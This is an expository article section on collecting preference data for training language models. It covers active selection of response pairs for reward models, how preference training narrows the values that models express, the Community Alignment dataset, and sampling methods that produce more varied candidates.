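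Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which made each label more informative under every rule. Such comparisons could help determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, which comparisons within a single prompt don't show. An AI reward model can make them by subtracting one score from the other, but a person would have to read two prompts and decide whether, say, a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

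Cercola and colleagues ran a smaller test with Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, and again used an AI reward model as the annotator. Their program first picked a response that was probably among the best, then chose a rival to compare it with. Depending on the setting, the rival was another strong response, one for which the predicted result was most uncertain, or a balance between the two. A reward model trained on 1,400 of these labels predicted the annotator's choices with 59.7% accuracy at the best setting, against 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

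The larger gain comes from a single run, and accuracy with random pairs was lower with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so the measurements are noisy. The best balance also changed, from an even mix with 1,400 labels to only strong rivals with 3,500. Still, every setting beat random selection at both sizes.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model generate 16 responses to each prompt, using top-k sampling with k = 5. The reward model had 100 small output networks, and each gave its own prediction for every possible pair of responses. The program selected the pair on which these predictions varied most.

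This rule distinguishes disagreement among the networks from a predicted split among people. If all 100 networks predict that people will split 50–50, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. If half of them predict a 90% chance that A wins and half predict a 10% chance, the average is also 50%, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth. A rule that selects pairs with an average prediction near 50% would treat both pairs the same.

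Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question about whether a comment on drinking water is positive or negative. Among the pairs formed from 16 responses, the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." For a question about an executive order on gold, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences, while the responses in the most informative pair reached the same conclusion with different supporting arguments. The researchers chose these examples before the reward model had learned from any labels, when the networks still had random weights. At that stage the networks disagree mainly where the responses differ in content, so the rule filters out near-duplicates.

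With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched an offline method that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues projected a 1,000-fold gain by fitting curves to their results and extending them to a million choices, at which point the offline method would need a billion to match it.

Even the tenfold gain reflects more than pair selection, because the full method also sampled from the current policy and updated both models continuously. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that made the same continuous updates but picked two of the 16 responses at random. That version also did much better than the offline method, and active selection improved the results further.

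All of these choices were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored each response, and a program used the Bradley–Terry formula to draw choices from the scores. The experiment used the same simulator to evaluate the finished policies. It therefore shows that the method efficiently learns the preferences of a simulated annotator whose choices follow the formula exactly and are unaffected by fatigue.

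Other work is encouraging but has similar limits. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selected pairs from Anthropic's data, trained reward models on them, and used those models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Its method beat five alternatives, including random selection, at all three labelling budgets, but two AI reward models judged the responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) argues that popular public datasets still use fixed rules to form pairs. Its system for comparing selection methods updates an estimate of each response's quality as labels arrive.

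These studies count labels, but projects pay for annotators' time. A pair whose label is hard for a reward model to predict may also take a person longer to judge, and real annotators may be less consistent on such pairs than a simulator is. If selected pairs took twice as long to judge, a method that needed half as many labels would save no time. Researchers could check this by giving one group of annotators selected pairs and another group random pairs for the same number of hours.

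Until someone runs that test, the safest part of active selection is probably the simplest step, generating more responses than needed and dropping near-duplicates before anyone reads them. A project that goes further should still set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing, because selected pairs are unusual by design, and accuracy or agreement on them are poor predictors of how the reward model will do on the policy's ordinary responses.

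## When repeated sampling gives the same kind of answer

Generating a large pool of responses and dropping the near-duplicates helps annotators only if the pool contains more than one kind of answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model nearly always gives secular replies, annotators can choose between many wordings of secular comfort, but their choices won't show who wanted a religious reply.

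### Different words and different answers

Ordinary sampling can vary the wording of replies without varying their content much. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from GPT-4o to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" at temperature 1, no two were identical, but all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. An annotator could choose between them only by phrasing. When they asked the same model for a set of replies expressing different values, one reply offered to talk through the task, another suggested trying it for five minutes, and another defended slowing down for a conversation.

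Suppose 4% of a model's replies to the message about a loss are religious and a program draws each reply independently. The chance that a set of K replies contains at least one religious reply is 1 − 0.96ᴷ, which is 8% for a pair and 15% for a set of four, so most annotators never get to choose one. Even a pool of 16, from which a program could pick the most varied few, contains one only 48% of the time.

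If 40% of annotators would choose a religious reply whenever they saw one, but only 15% of sets of four contained one, religious replies would receive only 6% of choices. A reward model would not learn from this low share that annotators dislike religious replies, because its loss compares a response only with others in the same set. But the other 85% of sets would give no information about this preference. The shortage matters more when a policy is trained to imitate the chosen responses, since only 6% of its examples would be religious. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that preference data can't show support for responses that were not among the candidates.

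### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues measured how far people's choices differ from what models write, using two value dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, equality and a say in decisions.

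The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked the best of four short responses. Three were hand-picked to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced middle. The fourth was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. On each dimension, a choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score was the average.

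People's scores spread widely around the midpoint in all five countries, with many people in every combination of the two dimensions. The countries differed little from one another.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged whether each answer fell to one side or the other of the balanced response. In English, nearly every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Raising the temperature did not steadily widen the range of values expressed, although the researchers tested none above 1.

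The 41% needs some caution because the scores leave out every case in which a person picked the default response. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Four equally popular responses would get 25% each, so the default was often the response people wanted. Including these choices shifted the scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

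Excluding the defaults also leaves few choices per person. If the prompts were evenly split between the two dimensions, an American's score on each would be based on about three choices. Someone who picked at random would typically score about 0.24 away from the midpoint, so some of the spread is noise rather than stable differences in values. This noise matters less for collecting preferences, because it is enough that people regularly pick responses that models seldom offer.

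Newer models also resemble one another. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), D K and Hatzel compared short stories by Reddit users with stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote from the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When one model wrote the reference and a person and a different model wrote the other two, annotators chose the second model's story 91% of the time. That figure comes from only 28 sets of stories, but automated judgments of thousands more showed the same pattern.

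### Why preference-tuned models give narrow answers

Preference training can turn a small majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the policy. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a religious one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the secular reply's score is then 0.41 points higher. If the starting model gave the two equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy favours the secular reply by about 58 to 1, or 98% to 2%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that policies amplify majorities in this way when groups disagree. It attributes the loss of diversity to the form of the penalty and proposes separate controls for how varied the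 policy's responses are and how close they stay to the original model's.

Annotators' preferences may add to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to favour text to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct responses. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore still reward conventional answers.

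Several findings suggest that the narrowing comes mainly from preference training rather than from earlier fine-tuning on example responses. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then reduced it. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the repeated answers had the same meaning. Such agreement isn't always a fault, since some questions have only one true answer. Among the ten models in the story study, the one trained only on examples repeated its own narratives least. Fine-tuning on examples can also make a model's output more varied than its training data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse*.

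Raising the temperature is a poor way to undo the narrowing. If the choice between a secular and a religious reply depended on one token, turning 98–2 back into 60–40 would require a temperature of about 10, which would make every other token close to random. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. As the temperature rises, coverage of the good responses often increases at first, then falls as nonsensical tokens become more likely.

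D K and Hatzel tested sampling settings on three versions of one small model: after fine-tuning on examples, after DPO, and after further reinforcement learning. They tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0. Top-p had no consistent effect on how similar the model's stories were, and temperature clearly affected only the first version. These results come from an automated judge that matched human annotators on only 77% of the sets both judged, so it could have missed small effects.

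### Asking for four different responses at once

Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, which means generating candidates together so that one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They use a single prompt that tells one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one pass, so each response depends on the ones before it. The prompt doesn't mention religion, tradition or security.

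With independent sampling, an average of 15% of sets of four contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. These figures rose to 60% and 53% with the joint request. If each independent response had a 4% chance of being traditional, a set would need 23 responses to have about a 60% chance of containing at least one traditional response.

Negative correlation alone can't explain a gain this large, so at least part of it must come from the request making traditional and survival responses more common. Suppose the request had only spread the same share of traditional responses more evenly across the sets of four. This would help most when a quarter of all responses were traditional. Independent sampling would then put at least one in 68% of sets, and perfect spreading would put exactly one in every set, which is 1.46 times as many sets. Spreading could therefore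 raise coverage from 15% to at most 22% for traditional responses, and from 30% to at most 44% for survival responses.

### Whether a model can learn from the varied sets

The researchers next tested whether training could steer a model towards each end of the two dimensions. They used the opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models, often about values. Each prompt came with four candidates from one of three sources:

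- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at temperature 1
- the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models (an older set than the 21 in the survey)
- four responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together

A judge based on GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers then tried to pass this preference on to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four methods. They showed the model ten chosen responses as examples in its prompt, fine-tuned it on the chosen responses, or followed that fine-tuning with either DPO or reinforcement learning. The same judge then compared each adapted model's responses with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. This table averages the six results from the three fine-tuning methods and two model sizes:

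| Target value | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Jointly generated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%. Two thirds of the individual results for jointly generated candidates fall in that range, and the full range is 55% to 96%. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, which the original models already expressed. Showing examples in the prompt worked less well. With the smaller model and survival values, jointly generated examples produced a win rate of 43%, below the 49% from PRISM's original responses. This was the only one of 32 settings in which joint generation did not produce the highest win rate.

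The reinforcement learning results don't isolate the effect of generating candidates jointly, because the researchers also adjusted the penalty for drifting from the starting model to keep each model from collapsing. The penalty was often weaker for models trained on jointly generated candidates, which let them drift further. But DPO showed the same pattern, and its penalty didn't vary in this way.

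These training experiments used no human annotators. The researchers argue that it is fair to use the same AI judge for labelling and scoring, because they were testing whether training could pick up the judge's preferences, even if the judge sometimes misreads a value. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was right 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second.

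The defence holds for the comparison between sources. When independent samples express a value equally, as they often do, the judge's choice between them is arbitrary, and no training method can learn from arbitrary labels. But the defence doesn't show how much the varied sets would help with human labels. People also care about accuracy, length and tone, so a person's choice is weaker evidence about values than the judge's, even when the candidates differ clearly. The researchers call their positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested only two dimensions.

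### The Community Alignment dataset

*Community Alignment*, the human dataset collected next, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four responses, so the dataset yields almost 700,000 preference pairs. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or others might value. Annotators judged responses to prepared prompts and then to prompts they wrote themselves, in conversations of two to four turns.

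Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated every candidate. At the first turn, it wrote three responses together and a fourth, default response to a separate request for a short but full answer. From the second turn on, it wrote all four together. With the default included, researchers can measure how often people prefer a more ordinary answer to the deliberately varied ones. But the default may also differ in length or style because it came from a different request.

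Sets like these suit a single choice better than independent samples do, because they are less likely to contain near-duplicates that split the vote.

At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records who made each choice, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same candidates. A developer who pooled all the choices into one reward model would lose much of this information. Training could still turn a 60–40 split into 98–2, even with varied candidates. Learning what different groups want also requires a method that keeps their preferences separate.

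The annotators are not a representative sample. The researchers had to require some English, older people struggled with the annotation tool, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Subsets totalling 2,215 people are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, object that PRISM and Community Alignment mainly record preferences between general assistant responses, and so don't isolate the values behind those preferences. They started instead from people's answers to an international values survey. AI models turned each person's answers into a scenario with two responses, one that fitted the answers and one that took a contrasting view. Every pair therefore differs in a known value. But no person chose between the two responses, so the dataset doesn't show whether people would apply their survey answers when talking to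 a chatbot.

### Other ways to get different candidates

Developers can also generate candidates one at a time, showing the model its earlier responses and asking for a new one. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared this iterative method with listing several responses in one pass and with independent sampling. They used school mathematics problems, where responses can reach the same answer by different calculations. This table gives results for three of their five models:

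| Model | Method | Usable responses per problem | Distinct word sequences | Distinct calculation steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Independent | 4.2 | 45% | 35% | 91% |
| | Listing | 2.8 | 73% | 64% | 90% |
| | Iterative | 4.9 | 63% | 80% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | Independent | 4.9 | 38% | 32% | 94% |
| | Listing | 3.6 | 70% | 57% | 92% |
| | Iterative | 5.0 | 70% | 59% | 73% |
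| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Independent | 4.7 | 48% | 31% | 89% |
| | Listing | 2.3 | 66% | 65% | 73% |
| | Iterative | 4.2 | 68% | 62% | 87% |

Listing and the iterative method both gave more variety than independent sampling on all five models, in the calculations as well as the wording. But the figures for listing are inflated, because the researchers didn't say how many responses to list and the models produced fewer. Having fewer responses tends to raise the percentage of distinct word sequences. Two identical responses would score 50%, for example, while five would score 20%. The iterative method produced about as many responses as independent sampling, so its lead is more convincing.

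Listing needs one call to the model, while the iterative method needs one call per response, made one after another. The extra delay matters when an annotator is in the middle of a conversation.

*Verbalized sampling* is a variant of listing in which the model also outputs an estimate of how likely each response is. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among recent methods for making candidates more varied, but the estimates may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it, on simple questions, with a plain request for all the answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

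Responses can be sampled from many models, as PRISM did for the first turn of each conversation. This requires no special instructions, and each response is one that some model gives normally. In the training experiments, using many models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but far less than joint generation from one model. Adding more models doesn't supply the missing kinds of response if they all share the same leaning.

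The results for the iterative method were less encouraging in the story study. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and asked for one as different from them as possible. Models repeated themselves less, but an automated judge still found the models' stories much closer to one another than to human stories. The study measured only which of two stories was closer to a third, so the result could have looked the same even if all the models' stories had moved equally far apart. Inventing a different plot may also be harder than giving different advice, because a request for diverse values suggests several familiar positions.

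### Whether the added variety is the right kind

A request for diverse values produces whatever differences the model associates with those words, and other differences may stay small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at one such difference, how far a response agrees with the user. They had an AI model grade responses in three human preference datasets:

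| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users on pairs of responses) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, the two responses did not differ in agreement with the user, so those choices can't show whether people like being agreed with. When the responses did differ, people chose the one that agreed more 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who the annotators are, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge. The prompts also differ between the datasets, so differences in the candidate responses explain only part of the contrast.

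Developers who don't know which differences matter can ask people. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues recruited about 200 participants per country. Participants could describe a better response if none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own preferred responses to four more prompts. This helped the researchers decide which value dimensions to study. Asking people in this way can also reveal kinds of answers that no model would have produced.

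Jointly generated responses may also be ones the model would rarely give when sampled independently, so comparing them may do little to help a reward model judge the policy's ordinary responses. Independent samples are more relevant if a developer only wants to polish the policy's existing answers, but a developer who wants the policy to be able to answer differently needs data on those other answers. In the training experiments, DPO and reinforcement learning both started from a model already fine-tuned on the chosen responses, which should have made such answers more common.

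More variety can also lower quality. In the mathematics tests, accuracy fell by 4 points or less in eight of the ten comparisons with independent sampling. In the other two, it fell by 16 points when Qwen3-4B-Thinking listed its responses and by 21 when Qwen3-14B wrote them iteratively. Troshin and colleagues note that some of the loss may come from answers their program failed to read. On a question with one correct answer, asking for different positions could simply produce errors.

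Poor quality would also make the preferences harder to interpret. If the religious reply to someone's loss is clumsy, annotators may reject it for the writing, and their choice would look like a preference for secular replies. A project could check by having people rate joint and independent responses one at a time, without seeing the rest of the set. If the joint responses score lower for clarity or accuracy, the request needs revising before annotators compare responses.
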